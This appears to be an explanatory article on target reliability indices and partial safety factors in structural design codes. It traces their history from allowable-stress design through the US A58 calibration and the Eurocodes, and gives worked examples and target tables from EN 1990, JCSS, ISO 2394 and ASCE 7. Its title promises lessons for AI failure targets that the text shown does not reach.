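# Target reliability indices and partial safety factors in structural design codes, and what they show about failure-probability targets for AI

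## What are a target reliability index and a partial safety factor?

A target reliability index is a number that a structural design code uses to limit a structure's probability of failure. A partial safety factor is a multiplier, such as 1.5 on a wind load, that allows for uncertainty in a single load or strength. Code committees choose the factors so that structures designed with them come close to the target, and engineers who apply the factors don't need to calculate probabilities. Most ordinary buildings and bridges in Europe and North America are designed under rules of this kind, which are a working precedent for anyone who wants numerical failure limits for AI systems.

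The European Committee for Standardization (CEN) publishes the Eurocodes, a set of ten European structural design standards. *Eurocode* (2002), numbered EN 1990, sets out the vocabulary for the other nine.

### Resistance, load effect and failure

Suppose a steel rod hangs from a ceiling and holds up a load. Its resistance, R, is the force at which it breaks. The load effect, E, is the force that the load produces in it. Engineers write the difference as a function, g = R − E, which is positive if the rod holds and zero or negative if it breaks.

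The boundary, g = 0, is a limit state, which separates structures that meet a requirement from those that do not. CEN distinguishes ultimate limit states, which concern collapse and the safety of people, from serviceability limit states, which concern use, comfort and appearance. A rod passes an ultimate limit state if it snaps, and a serviceability limit state if it stretches until a door beneath it jams. Real steel gives way gradually, so the sharp boundary is a simplification. In *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System*, Calgaro and Gulvanessian describe limit states as idealisations of undesirable events.

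Nobody knows R or E exactly. Steel varies between batches, loads vary with use and weather, and the formulas used to calculate R and E have errors. Engineers therefore treat R and E as random variables. The failure probability, P_f, is the calculated probability that the load effect E reaches or exceeds the resistance R during a stated period.

For structures these probabilities are tiny and awkward to compare, so the profession puts them on another scale. The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), an international expert body, gives the standard definition in JCSS's *Reliability*, a chapter of its Probabilistic Model Code:

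β = −Φ⁻¹(P_f)

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, the area under the bell curve to the left of a given point, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, which finds the point from the area. The result, β (beta), is the reliability index, and a higher β means a safer structure.

| β | Failure probability | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1 in 93 |
| 3.1 | 9.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3.8 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 14,000 |
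| 4.2 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 75,000 |
| 4.7 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 770,000 |
| 5.2 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10 million |

The scale is nonlinear, and raising β from 3.8 to 4.7 cuts the failure probability by a factor of more than fifty. *Reliability based structural design* (Vrouwenvelder, 2014) gives a rule of thumb that the failure probability is about 10 to the power −β for β between 1 and 4. At 3.8 this overstates the probability by a factor of two, which is close enough for a first impression, but at 5.2, outside that range, it overstates it by a factor of about sixty.

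A target reliability index is the value of β that designs made to a code should reach. For an ordinary building, EN 1990 gives a target of 3.8 over 50 years.

### The rod in numbers

Suppose rods of this type break at an average load of 76 kilonewtons (kN), about the weight of eight tonnes, with a standard deviation of 6 kN. The largest load on the rod in 50 years averages 38 kN, with a standard deviation of 8 kN. Both quantities follow normal distributions, and neither depends on the other.

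The margin R − E then follows a normal distribution too. Its mean is 76 − 38 = 38 kN. Variances of independent quantities add, so its standard deviation is √(6² + 8²) = 10 kN. The rod fails if the margin drops to zero, which lies 3.8 standard deviations below the mean. In general, with μ for a mean and σ for a standard deviation:

β = (μ_R − μ_E) / √(σ_R² + σ_E²) = 38 / 10 = 3.8

The table turns this into a failure probability of about 7 in 100,000.

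In this simple case, β is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and failure. With other distributions, it only restates the failure probability. Analysts often use lognormal distributions for strengths, which cannot fall below zero, and Gumbel distributions, which have a longer upper tail, for the largest load in a period. These distributions make β harder to calculate but don't change its definition.

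An older way to describe this rod's safety is a single safety factor, the mean strength divided by the mean load, which here is exactly 2. This factor doesn't account for scatter. If the load still averages 38 kN but has a standard deviation of 12 kN instead of 8, the safety factor is still 2, but the standard deviation of the margin rises to 13.4 kN, β falls to 2.8, and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 430, some 32 times the earlier figure. If the rod instead carries a tank whose weight hardly varies, with the same mean and a standard deviation of 4 kN, the safety factor is again 2, but the failure probability is about 7 in 100 million.

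Köhler (2020), in *Calibration*, works a similar problem in reverse, starting from a target β and finding the strength a tension rod needs. The coefficient of variation (standard deviation divided by mean) is 0.34 for the load and 0.10 for the strength. To reach a β of 3.8, the rod needs a mean strength of about 2.6 times the mean load. A fixed factor of 2 between the means would give a β below 3.8.

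### Reference periods

The rod's failure probability of 7 in 100,000 is for 50 years, because E was the largest load in 50 years. The largest load in a single year would usually be smaller, so the failure probability would be lower. Engineers call the time over which they count a failure probability the reference period, and it is usually one year or 50 years. Vrouwenvelder remarks that practically every statement about a structure's reliability is meaningless without a period of time. *Aspects of Structural Safety* (Köhler, 2021) quotes the definition of structural safety in the international standard ISO 2394, which requires a member to avoid its ultimate limit states with a specified reliability "during a specified period of time".

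Converting between periods is easy if each year is a fresh and independent draw. To survive n years the rod must survive every one of them, so its probability of surviving n years is its one-year survival probability to the power n:

1 − P_f(n years) = (1 − P_f(1 year))ⁿ

A β of 4.7 for one year means a failure probability of 1.3 in a million. Over 50 independent years, this probability grows to about 65 in a million, which corresponds to a β of 3.8. The two values therefore express the same requirement, and EN 1990 lists both. A β of 3.8 for one year would be a much weaker requirement.

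CEN says the formula applies only when the main uncertainty comes from loads whose yearly maxima are statistically independent. Wind loads come close to this, but a rod's strength is not independent from year to year, because an undetected flaw weakens the same rod every year. If one of 10,000 rods has a flaw so bad that the first year's load will break it, and the rest are sound, the failure probability in the first year is 1 in 10,000. The formula then predicts about 50 failures in 50 years, but only one rod will fail.

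In *Annual reliability requirements for bridges and viaducts*, De Vries, Steenbergen and Maljaars (2023) analyse a realistic concrete bridge with a 50-metre span, whose own weight makes up 70% of the load. Only the traffic load varies from year to year in their calculation, while resistance, self-weight and the errors of the engineering models stay the same. Failure is most probable in the bridge's first years, because each year of survival is evidence that the bridge is not one of the weak ones. They assume no deterioration and no growth in traffic, either of which would push the risk towards the end of the bridge's life.

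The calculations by de Vries and colleagues also show the error in the simple formula, which treats years as independent. The Dutch public works agency, Rijkswaterstaat, requires a β of 3.3 over 30 years for many existing bridges, which the formula converts to an annual β of about 4.2. For the concrete bridge, de Vries and colleagues calculate a β of 3.7 in the worst year, a failure probability nearly seven times as high. A 50-year target thus sets the total failure probability but not how it is spread across the years, so they prefer annual requirements for assessing old or temporary structures.

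### Characteristic values, design values and partial factors

In everyday design, an engineer sizing a rod for a shop ceiling skips this arithmetic and starts from the characteristic value of each load and strength, a standard value set at an agreed point of its distribution. For a strength, CEN uses the 5% fractile, the value that 5% of specimens would fall below in an unlimited series of tests. For wind, snow and other climatic loads, it uses the level that the largest load in a year has a 2% chance of exceeding, which happens once in 50 years on average. For self-weight, which varies little, the mean is enough. Where there are too few data to determine a fractile, the standard allows a nominal value based on experience.

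The partial factor then turns the characteristic value into a more cautious design value. The engineer multiplies loads by their factors and divides strengths by theirs. American codes call the two kinds load factors and resistance factors, and their resistance factors are numbers below one that multiply the strength. The check itself is one line:

γ_F × E_k ≤ R_k / γ_M

The subscript k marks characteristic values, γ_F is the partial factor on the load, and γ_M is the partial factor on the strength. The factored load must not exceed the factored strength.

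For the hanging rod, the 5% fractile of strength is 76 − 1.645 × 6 = 66.1 kN. The example gives the distribution of the largest load in 50 years, but the code defines the characteristic load by its chance of being exceeded in one year. A load with a 98% chance of not being exceeded in one year has a 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%, chance of not being exceeded in 50. In the rod's load distribution, the 36% point is 35.2 kN. EN 1990 recommends a factor of 1.5 on variable loads. For steel, Taras (2021), in a history of design rules presented to the JCSS, lists 1.25 where breaking strength governs and 1.0 to 1.1 where the strength at first yielding governs. The factored load is 1.5 × 35.2 = 52.8 kN and the factored strength is 66.1 / 1.25 = 52.9 kN, so the rod narrowly passes.

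So does the rod with the erratic load, whose β was only 2.8. The factor of 1.5 applies to variable loads in general, and nobody adjusts it to the scatter of a particular one. Partial factors can, however, differ between kinds of load. For checks that a structure will not tip over, CEN recommends 1.5 on variable loads that push towards overturning but only 1.10 on permanent ones, because engineers can predict the weight of a concrete slab far better than the weight of a crowd. A load that helps to hold the structure down gets a factor of 0.90, because it may prove lighter than expected. When two variable loads act together, the engineer reduces the less important one, to 0.7 of its characteristic value for an office floor or 0.6 for wind, because the two seldom peak at once.

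### Four levels of decision

Engineers can decide whether a structure is safe enough in four ways, which differ in how much of the uncertainty they represent.

The simplest approach is a single safety factor. In Taras's chronology, steel designers for decades divided the yield stress by a factor between 1.5 and 1.7, until partial factors arrived around 1990. That one factor had to cover every source of uncertainty. Köhler shows the effect of this using a simple beam that carries its own weight and a single variable load at midspan. As the beam gets longer, its own weight accounts for more of the bending. Köhler tuned one safety factor to a range of spans, then tuned a set of three partial factors to the same range, aiming for a β of 4.2 each time. The squared deviations from the target added up to 1.88 with the single factor and 0.026 with the three. Changing the single factor raises or lowers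 the reliability of all the beams together, whereas the partial factors can also reduce the differences between spans.

Most modern codes use partial factors by default, and designers work with them daily. Specialists call the method semi-probabilistic, or Level 1, because probability is used to set the factors but does not appear in the design check. A committee sets the factors for a whole domain of structures, using general assumptions about loads, materials and consequences, so a particular structure may be above or below the target. The method also checks one member and one failure mode at a time, and does not cover how the failure of that member affects the rest of the building.

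An explicit reliability calculation (Levels 2 and 3) applies the method of the worked example to a real structure. The analyst describes every important quantity by a distribution, computes β and compares it with the target. Level 2 uses an approximation that is accurate enough for most structures. Level 3 solves the full problem, but according to CEN, code writers seldom use it because the statistical data are often missing. The users of these methods are researchers, specialists who assess old bridges or unusual designs, and the committees that calibrate partial factors. EN 1990 permits a designer to use them directly, though the relevant authority may set conditions. Before EN 1990 came into force, Calgaro and Gulvanessian called the choice of different β values for different structures "a specialist activity". More than a decade later, Vrouwenvelder still found mainly partial factors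 in daily practice.

At Level 4, explicit risk analysis, the reliability target is not fixed in advance. The analyst considers both the probability and the consequences of failure, and looks for the design with the best expected outcome, counting lives, money and environmental damage. Köhler (2020), in *Reliability requirements for structural engineering decision making*, reserves this for exceptional structures and for deriving the reliability targets used in simpler methods. It requires a great deal of expertise and a decision about whose preferences count. When the result is to become a rule in a code, Köhler says the preferences should be society's, with the code committee acting as its representative.

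## How did failure probabilities enter building codes?

Until the 1960s, engineers kept structures safe by limiting stress. They calculated the stress that the expected loads would produce in a member, assuming it behaved elastically, and checked that this was below a fixed fraction of the stress at which the member would yield, break or buckle. A limit of 60% of the yield stress, for example, meant a factor of safety of 5/3. The structural engineer Bruce Ellingwood writes that nobody knew the risk of failure at such a limit, which was a value judgement that the standard's writers based on past experience. His account is in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, formerly the National Bureau of Standards).

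The fractions varied with the material. A 1980 National Bureau of Standards report, *Development of a Probability Based Load Criterion for American National Standard A58*, lists some from American codes: about two-thirds of the yield stress for steel beams, half the yield stress for the reinforcing bars in concrete, and 20 to 25% of the strength of small flawless specimens for timber.

As with the hanging rod, a single factor did not give a fixed level of safety. The method worked worst when two loads opposed each other. In an example from the same report, the weight of a tower presses on its windward edge with 400 pounds per square inch (psi) and the wind pulls on it with 500, which leaves a tension of 100. The material can take 200, so the tower seems to have a safety factor of 2. But if the wind load is only 20% higher, it pulls with 600 psi, the tension reaches 200, and the edge cracks.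 Engineers have blamed the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England on this weakness in the method.

### Factors first, probabilities later

The modern method combines separate safety factors with calculated probabilities, which developed separately. Galambos, in *Load and Resistance Factor Design* (1981), recounts that in the 1950s Alfred Pugsley suggested multiple factors in England, Soviet engineers wrote a specification that used them, and the American Concrete Institute began discussions that led to its own set. By 1977 the institute required 0.9 times the strength of a concrete beam to be at least 1.4 times the dead load (the structure's own weight and permanent fittings) plus 1.7 times the live load (people, furniture and movable goods). These factors were still set largely by judgement.

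Experience with aircraft design in the Second World War suggested that engineers could quantify the uncertainty in loads and strengths, and in the 1950s Alfred Freudenthal set out a probabilistic theory of structural safety in a series of papers. Calculating a failure probability from this theory requires the joint probability distribution of all the uncertain quantities, but engineers often had only enough data to estimate an average and a measure of scatter for each.

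During the 1960s and early 1970s, researchers found a way to work with only those two numbers. One of them was C. Allin Cornell of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who published an early proposal, *A Probability-Based Structural Code*, in 1969. Specialists call the approach first-order second-moment: "second-moment" because it uses means and variances, and "first-order" because it replaces a curved limit state with a straight-line approximation. For a resistance R and a load effect E, with means μ and coefficients of variation V, Galambos gives a simple version:

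β = ln(μ_R / μ_E) / √(V_R² + V_E²)

Galambos applied it to a steel floor beam running over two spans. The American steel specification of 1978 let designers choose between allowable-stress design and plastic design, which counts on the beam's strength after parts of it have yielded. The allowable-stress beam had a mean strength 2.6 times the mean load effect. With coefficients of variation of 0.13 for strength and 0.11 for load, its β was 5.6. Plastic design led to a lighter beam with a β of 3.5. These values correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 90 million and 1 in 4,300, for the same floor under the same specification. Nobody had chosen this difference, which was hard to see before engineers could calculate β.

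Canada issued the first steel design specification that took this approach, in 1974.

### European committees and their first targets

In Europe, international committees did much of this work. In 1961 the European Concrete Committee (CEB) prompted the engineering associations to set up a Liaison Committee, according to fib, the International Federation for Structural Concrete. Ten years later the Liaison Committee created the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), whose definition of β appears above. Its first chairman was Julio Ferry-Borges of Portugal, who held the post until 1989. Vrouwenvelder's *The Joint Committee on Structural Safety*, a note from around 2001, describes the committee's founding idea that safety principles should be the same for all materials and types of structural element. The JCSS wrote background documents for the bodies that made the rules, but had no power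 to make rules itself.

Several of these documents appeared between 1975 and 1977. A volume from the Joint Committee on Structural Safety (1975) brought together the Soviet loading rules and a Nordic proposal for safety codes. The committee's *First order reliability concepts for design codes* (1976), better known as CEB Bulletin 112, documented the new method for code writers. Bulletin 116, fib's *International System of Unified Standard Codes of Practise for Structures* (1976), was a third draft of common rules for all types of construction and material. In 1977 the Construction Industry Research and Information Association (CIRIA) in London published Report 63, on rationalising the safety factors in structural codes.

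The Nordic committee, NKB, was closer to government than the others. As NKB's *Structure for Building Regulations* (1978) sets out, its members were the building authorities of Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway and Sweden, and its task was to coordinate their technical regulations. Another NKB report of the same year, number 36, contained a full table of annual targets, which Vrouwenvelder (2023), in *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice*, reproduces:

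| Consequences of failure | Ductile failure, with extra capacity | Ductile failure, no extra capacity | Brittle failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Serious | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Very serious | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

A ductile member bends or stretches before it fails, which warns people and lets other members take over some of the load, while a brittle member snaps. The acceptable failure probability falls by a factor of about 10,000 from the top left of the table to the bottom right.

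According to Vrouwenvelder, no code contained a formal target before 1970, researchers worked on the question until about 1985, and targets then began to enter codes. The published target reliability indices ranged from 3.0 in the United States to 4.7 in Germany, with 3.3 in Belgium, 3.6 in the Netherlands, above 4 in Britain (from the CIRIA report) and 4.2 in the Nordic countries.

Part of this spread comes from mixing reference periods. The German 4.7 was for one year, and the German researchers König and Hosser paired it with 3.8 for 50 years, the same two values that EN 1990 later gave for ordinary buildings. The Nordic 4.2 was also annual, and it becomes about 3.2 over 50 years if the years are treated as independent. The American 3.0 was already for 50 years. Over 50 years, the three targets therefore range from 3.0 to 3.8. That gap is smaller than the one between the original numbers,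 but the American target still allowed nearly twenty times the failure probability of the German one.

### The American calibration of 1979–80

Steel designers were the first in the United States to use probability to work out a complete set of factors. Research began at Washington University in St. Louis in 1969, and by 1978 Galambos and colleagues had a draft specification, which several design offices tried out. Galambos recalls that the strength side went fairly smoothly and that the loads were the main difficulty. Snow weighs the same on a steel roof as on a timber one, and a steel committee had no authority to decide how much snow everyone should design for. If each material's committee chose its own load factors, an engineer designing a building with concrete floors, a steel frame and aluminium cladding would have to work with three sets of loads.

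American National Standard A58 was the obvious place for common load factors because it covered only the loads on buildings. The National Bureau of Standards ran its secretariat. Ellingwood, who worked at the bureau, agreed in 1978 to lead the project and arranged for Galambos, Cornell and James MacGregor, a concrete specialist at the University of Alberta, to join him in the summer of 1979. They covered reinforced concrete, prestressed concrete, structural steel, cold-formed steel, aluminium, masonry and glued-laminated timber. Representatives of ten industry and research bodies, including the Brick Institute of America and the American Iron and Steel Institute, came to the bureau for a day to advise them.

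Their procedure had four steps.

**Step 1** was to calculate the β that existing standards implied. The team described each load and strength by a mean, a coefficient of variation and a type of distribution. They set the mean dead load 5% above the value in the design calculations, because many engineers believed that designers tend to underestimate it. The coefficient of variation was 0.10 for dead load, 0.25 for the largest live load in 50 years, 0.37 for wind, and more than 1 for earthquakes. Some of these figures came from surveys and tests, and others were professional estimates. The team then calculated β for typical members that just satisfied the 1979 rules.

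**Step 2** was to look at the results, which were far from uniform:

| Member | Main loads | β |
|---|---|---|
| Steel beam | Dead + live | 2.5 |
| Steel beam | Dead + snow | 2.9 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, bending | Dead + live | 2.8 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, bending | Dead + snow | 3.1 |
| Reinforced concrete beam, shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead + live | 2.0 |
| Glued-laminated timber beam | Dead + live | 2.2 to 2.6 |
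| Brick wall, inspected work | Dead + live | 7.4 |
| The same wall, uninspected work | Dead + live | 4.7 |
| Steel beam, Boston | Dead + live + earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beam, Los Angeles | Dead + live + earthquake | 1.5 |

Most members in bending or compression nevertheless had reliability indices between 2.5 and 3.0 under the common load combinations, and the profession generally considered such designs satisfactory. The four engineers therefore set the target at 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow, 2.5 when wind was included, and 1.75 when earthquake load was included. These targets correspond to calculated failure probabilities over 50 years of about 1 in 740, 1 in 160 and 1 in 25. "Failure" here means that a member reaches a limit state, which does not necessarily cause a collapse.

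The values for wind were low because all the codes in the study let designers raise the allowable stresses by a third, or use only three-quarters of the factored loads, when wind acted together with other loads. The team suspected that real buildings performed better than the calculations implied, since cladding and neighbouring members share the load, but could not quantify the effect. They kept the lower targets and challenged the profession to choose among four options: show that simple wind and earthquake calculations are conservative, show that safety under gravity loads is higher than it needs to be, explain why lower safety is right for wind and earthquakes, or raise safety for wind and earthquakes. They saw arguments for and against each option and thought a technical report was the wrong place to decide.

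**Step 3** was to find load factors that would reproduce these targets. For each ratio of live to dead load, the team worked out the strength that a member needs to reach the target exactly. A fixed set of factors gives a slightly different strength. They searched for the factors that minimized the sum of the squared differences, giving the most weight to the most common ratios.

The mathematics did not have the last word. The best factor for dead load was about 1.10, but the team doubted that engineers would accept a number so low and fixed it at 1.2. For live load the best factor depended on the material. It was 2.10 for steel beams, 1.83 for concrete beams with high-strength bars, and 4.10 for brick walls if they were to keep a β of 7.5. The team chose 1.6 for everyone, for snow as well as live load, and let the resistance factors absorb the difference. With 1.6 instead of 2.10 on the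 load, for instance, the best resistance factor for a steel beam dropped from 0.96 to 0.78. The full set, with D for dead load, L for live load, S for snow, W for wind and E for earthquake, was:

- 1.4 D
- 1.2 D + 1.6 L
- 1.2 D + 1.6 S + (0.5 L or 0.8 W)
- 1.2 D + 1.3 W + 0.5 L
- 1.2 D + 1.5 E + (0.5 L or 0.2 S)
- 0.9 D − (1.3 W or 1.5 E)

A member must pass all of them. The last line deals with the cooling-tower problem by reducing the weight that holds a structure down and increasing the wind load that lifts it. The team compromised here too, because a β of 2.5 would have needed a wind factor of 1.5. They preferred to keep the 1.3 that applies when a full wind load adds to the dead load, and accepted a target of 2.0.

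**Step 4** provided charts for the committees that write the standards for each material. A committee that knew the mean and scatter of a structural member's strength could read off the β that any resistance factor would give. For a member with a mean strength 10% above the nominal value and a coefficient of variation of 0.15, a resistance factor of 0.70 gives a β between 3.3 and 3.8, and a factor of 0.85 gives a β between 2.6 and 2.8.

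The new rules changed typical designs very little. With a resistance factor of 0.85, a typical steel roof beam would have to be 4% stronger than before, and a typical floor beam could be 4% weaker. But reliability became more consistent. In a representative set of cases, β for steel beams ranged from 2.1 to 3.1 under the old specification and from 2.5 to 3.0 under the new factors. The team wanted this modest outcome because they held that codes should evolve cautiously and that the new designs should be, overall, essentially the same as those of accepted practice.

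### Why each material group chose its own β

The bureau's team used the targets of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.75 only to calculate the load factors. It did not recommend a β for steel, concrete or masonry standards, and said there was "no reason to force the design profession to adopt a uniform value".

Standard A58's committee was responsible for loads, while the material committees, whose members knew how materials behave, were responsible for strength. The material committees had to consider factors that a load standard could not take into account: whether a member gives warning before it fails, how often a design situation comes up, and what a failure would lead to. They could also set different values within one standard. In their 1978 proposal for steel, Ravindra and Galambos had given connections a failure probability about 300 times lower than that of the members they join, because a connection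 costs little and its failure is very serious. The bureau's report calls the size of that difference arbitrary.

Letting each material's committee choose its own β was technically easy, because a committee could raise or lower β through its resistance factor without changing the loads. It also avoided a likely conflict. A single β of 3.0 would have required the masonry industry to give up most of the margin in its inspected walls, and timber designers to add material. Instead, the masonry committee could keep its β near 7.5 with a resistance factor of 0.22, or lower it to 5.0 with a factor of 0.41. However, the differences between materials remained, and each committee had to decide whether its own level was justified.

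### From expert report to law

The A58 committee adopted the load factors in the 1982 edition of its standard. The American Society of Civil Engineers took over publication in 1985, and the standard is now called ASCE 7. The American Institute of Steel Construction followed with a design specification in 1986, timber standard writers followed in 1995, and the American Concrete Institute put the factors in an appendix to its 1996 standard. Looking back after two decades, Ellingwood found the load factors essentially unchanged.

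None of these documents was law. Rossberg and Leon explain in *Evolution of Codes in the USA* that the US Constitution leaves building regulation to the states, and that many states leave it to cities, townships or counties. They distinguish a standard, which experts write on a narrow subject, from a building code, which a legislature enacts. Private organisations publish model codes, which are complete drafts that a state or city can enact with its own changes. A model code can require the use of a standard by referring to it.

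The experts' procedures therefore matter. A58 was a voluntary consensus standard, so a committee of researchers, officials, and industry and professional groups had to approve it after letting affected parties comment and considering opposing views fairly. The International Code Council, which three regional model-code organisations formed in 1994, accepts only standards from bodies with an accredited or similar process. Its own hearings are poorly suited to technical argument, because a typical proposal gets about 15 minutes and members dealt with more than 2,000 proposed changes to the first International Building Code, published in 2000. Rossberg and Leon say that members have come to rely increasingly on standards and the experts who write them.

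An engineer who checks an office floor against 1.2 D + 1.6 L is therefore following a local law. That law enacts a model code, the code refers to a load standard, and the standard's factors come from the bureau's report. States and cities can amend the text, though Rossberg and Leon find that most of their amendments are administrative rather than technical. Some large rural areas have no building code.

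Europe reached a similar arrangement more slowly. A first draft of Eurocode 1 appeared in 1984. ISO, the international standards body, published an edition of ISO 2394, its general principles of structural reliability, in 1998 and a later one in 2015 (ISO, 2015). *Koordination und Entwicklung eines probabilistischen Sicherheitskonzepts für neue und bestehende Tragwerke* (Diamantidis, 1999) describes how a JCSS working party of about 30 people checked the safety levels of the draft Eurocodes between 1996 and 1998. The working party then turned to a code for direct probabilistic design, which became the JCSS Probabilistic Model Code of 2001. ISO 2394 already treated full probabilistic calculation as equivalent to partial factors, but as Vrouwenvelder explained, only partial factors had detailed standards behind them. The Model Code, which remains an expert document rather than a legal one,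 was meant to provide that detail for probabilistic calculation.

EN 1990 followed in 2002, with an amendment in 2005. *Eurocode 3* (2015), a survey in the journal *Steel Construction*, reports that from April 2010 the Eurocodes were obligatory for structural design and countries had to withdraw their own codes. Each country's National Annex sets the nationally determined parameters, including many of the partial factors, so two neighbouring countries can have different levels of safety under the same European standard. Earlier national practice had varied too. Vrouwenvelder reports an international enquiry from 2000 in which seven of twelve countries gave a range of annual targets and five gave a single value.

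A second generation of the Eurocodes is now replacing the first. Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023) examined its safety level in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has published material from a June 2025 workshop to help countries put the new standards into practice, but it still lists the 2002 edition of EN 1990 with its amendment. Köhler, Sørensen and Ellingwood (2025), in *Codes and standards for structural design*, note that most design standards still contain simplified semi-probabilistic methods.

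Ellingwood doubts that the American reform would have succeeded under any organisation other than the National Bureau of Standards. Engineers saw the bureau's building centre as representing the whole profession and not a special interest, and the people who did the work understood both structural engineering and the mathematics of reliability. The bureau had also worked on live loads since 1924, and its staff had investigated several of the disasters that exposed the weaknesses of the old codes, including the San Fernando earthquake of 1971 and the collapse of the Hartford Civic Arena roof in 1978. Ellingwood led the project, so he is not an impartial witness, but Galambos, who came to it from the steel side, had likewise concluded by 1981 that load factors for everyone needed a broader base than any one material's committee could offer.

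## Which reliability targets do the codes set?

EN 1990 sorts structures into three consequence classes by the harm that their failure would do, and recommends a reliability index for each class. The values for ultimate limit states, from BSI's *Eurocode — Basis of structural design* (2002), the British edition of the standard, are:

| Class | Harm if it fails | Examples | β, 1 year | β, 50 years | Failure probability, 50 years |
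|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC1 | Low | Greenhouses, farm storage buildings | 4.2 | 3.3 | 1 in 2,100 |
| CC2 | Medium | Homes, offices | 4.7 | 3.8 | 1 in 14,000 |
| CC3 | High | Grandstands, concert halls | 5.2 | 4.3 | 1 in 117,000 |

These indices apply to structural members, such as beams and columns, and a member can be in a higher or lower class than its building. The standard gives no index for members more critical than CC3, because each one needs individual consideration.

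Holický, Marková and Sýkora (2014), in *Target Reliability Levels in Present Standards*, treat the one-year and 50-year values in each row as the same level of reliability, which is only roughly true. If years are independent, the CC2 values match, but an annual β of 4.2 converts to 3.2 over 50 years and 5.2 converts to 4.4. An engineer who checks a concert hall against the 50-year value can accept a failure probability 1.7 times as high as one who uses the annual value. For a greenhouse, the 50-year value is stricter.

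The standard also labels these numbers inconsistently. One annex calls them minimum values, and another gives the CC2 pair as target values. Köhler points out that the distinction affects how a committee uses them. If 3.8 is a minimum, no design may fall below it, so the average has to be higher, whereas a target allows some designs to fall below 3.8 as long as the average is 3.8.

### The second-generation Eurocode

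The new edition of EN 1990, which CEN published in March 2023, adds a consequence class at each end of the scale, CC0 and CC4. Designers may use rules other than the Eurocodes for CC0, according to *EN 1990 Eurocode* (Formichi, 2025), a presentation by the chair of the responsible subcommittee. A draft amendment that CEN circulated in 2024 gives masts in uninhabited areas as an example of CC0. Its examples of CC3 include tall structures in cities and towers that carry crucial telecommunications. In the United Kingdom, the first-generation Eurocodes generally apply until 30 March 2028, according to BSI.

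The main target in the Eurocodes is still a reliability index of 3.8 over 50 years. Formichi describes it as the "central" reference value, and Köhler and colleagues assessed the new design rules against it.

Neither edition makes this number binding on designers. The partial factors are in a normative annex, which designers must follow, while the guidance on reliability indices is in informative annexes. A note in the new edition's main text lets each country set reliability levels in its National Annex, and Formichi says national authorities are responsible for the decision.

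Under the new text, the choice of a reliability level should account for the consequences of failure, how the structure would fail, the public's aversion to failure, and the expense of reducing the risk. The 2002 edition had a similar list, but Köhler notes that it quantified only the consequences. Vrouwenvelder observes in *Target reliabilities in codes of practice* that most national and regional codes also do not treat cost explicitly.

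### The JCSS table

The JCSS includes the cost of safety in its table. JCSS's *Target Reliability*, another chapter of the Probabilistic Model Code, gives these tentative values of β for one year:

| Relative cost of making the structure safer | Minor consequences | Moderate consequences | Large consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Normal | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Small | 4.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |

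The 4.2 in the centre of the table is the target for the most common design situation. These targets vary more with cost than with consequences. Going from large to small cost within a column cuts the permitted failure probability by a factor of 70 to 90, while going from minor to large consequences within a row cuts it by a factor of 9 to 20.

The consequence classes have a numerical definition, the ratio ρ (rho):

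ρ = (construction cost + direct cost of failure) / construction cost

Suppose an office building costs €20 million to build and its collapse would cause another €50 million of losses. Then ρ is 70/20, or 3.5. The JCSS classes are:

- **Minor**, with ρ below about 2: farm buildings, silos and masts.
- **Moderate**, with ρ from 2 to 5: offices, factories and blocks of flats.
- **Large**, with ρ from 5 to 10: main bridges, theatres, hospitals and high-rise buildings.

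The table stops at a ρ of 10, where a failure would cost nine times as much as the structure itself. If ρ is higher than this and the cost of failure is also large in absolute terms, JCSS calls the consequences extreme and recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might conclude that the structure should not be built at all. The condition about absolute cost excludes trivial cases. For example, a €1,000 garden wall that could crush a €30,000 car has a ρ of 31 but doesn't need a full cost-benefit analysis.

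Holický and colleagues find the definition of ρ unclear, because the phrase "direct failure costs" implies that there are indirect costs too. They chose to count both. If the collapse of an office building would close the surrounding streets and businesses for months, counting the indirect costs could move the building up a class.

The cost classes are even vaguer, since JCSS does not define them by an amount of money. It associates the normal class with loads and strengths whose coefficients of variation are between 0.1 and 0.3. When a load or strength has a coefficient above 0.4, as many earthquake and accident loads do, high reliability is prohibitively expensive, and JCSS recommends a lower target. When the coefficients for both load and strength are below 0.1, a little extra material greatly reduces the failure probability, so the target should be higher. Köhler objects that any choice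 from the table is ambiguous without a clear definition of the cost classes.

### ISO 2394 and ASCE 7

The international standard ISO 2394 has also used both cost and consequences, but its 1998 edition set targets for a structure's whole life. Holický (2017), in *Reliability Required for Heritage Structures*, reproduces them:

| Consequences of failure | High cost of safety | Moderate cost | Low cost |
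|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| Some | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| Moderate | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Great | 3.1 | 3.8 | 4.3 |

The current edition, ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), uses the JCSS table instead. According to Köhler, it also has a table of minimum values for cases where lives are at risk, and these values depend only on the relative cost of safety. In the final draft that Holický and colleagues examined, the annual minimums were 3.1, 3.7 and 4.2 for large, medium and small costs, the same as in the "minor consequences" column of the JCSS table.

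In the United States, ASCE 7 puts buildings into four risk categories. Showalter and Hyde describe these as running from the lowest hazard to human life (I) to the highest (IV), and ordinary buildings are in category II. The targets in the standard's first chapter also depend on how a structure fails. For loads other than earthquakes, tsunamis and extraordinary events, the values of β over 50 years are:

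| Type of failure | I | II | III | IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not sudden, and damage does not spread widely | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.25 | 3.5 |
| Either sudden or with widespread damage | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.75 | 4.0 |
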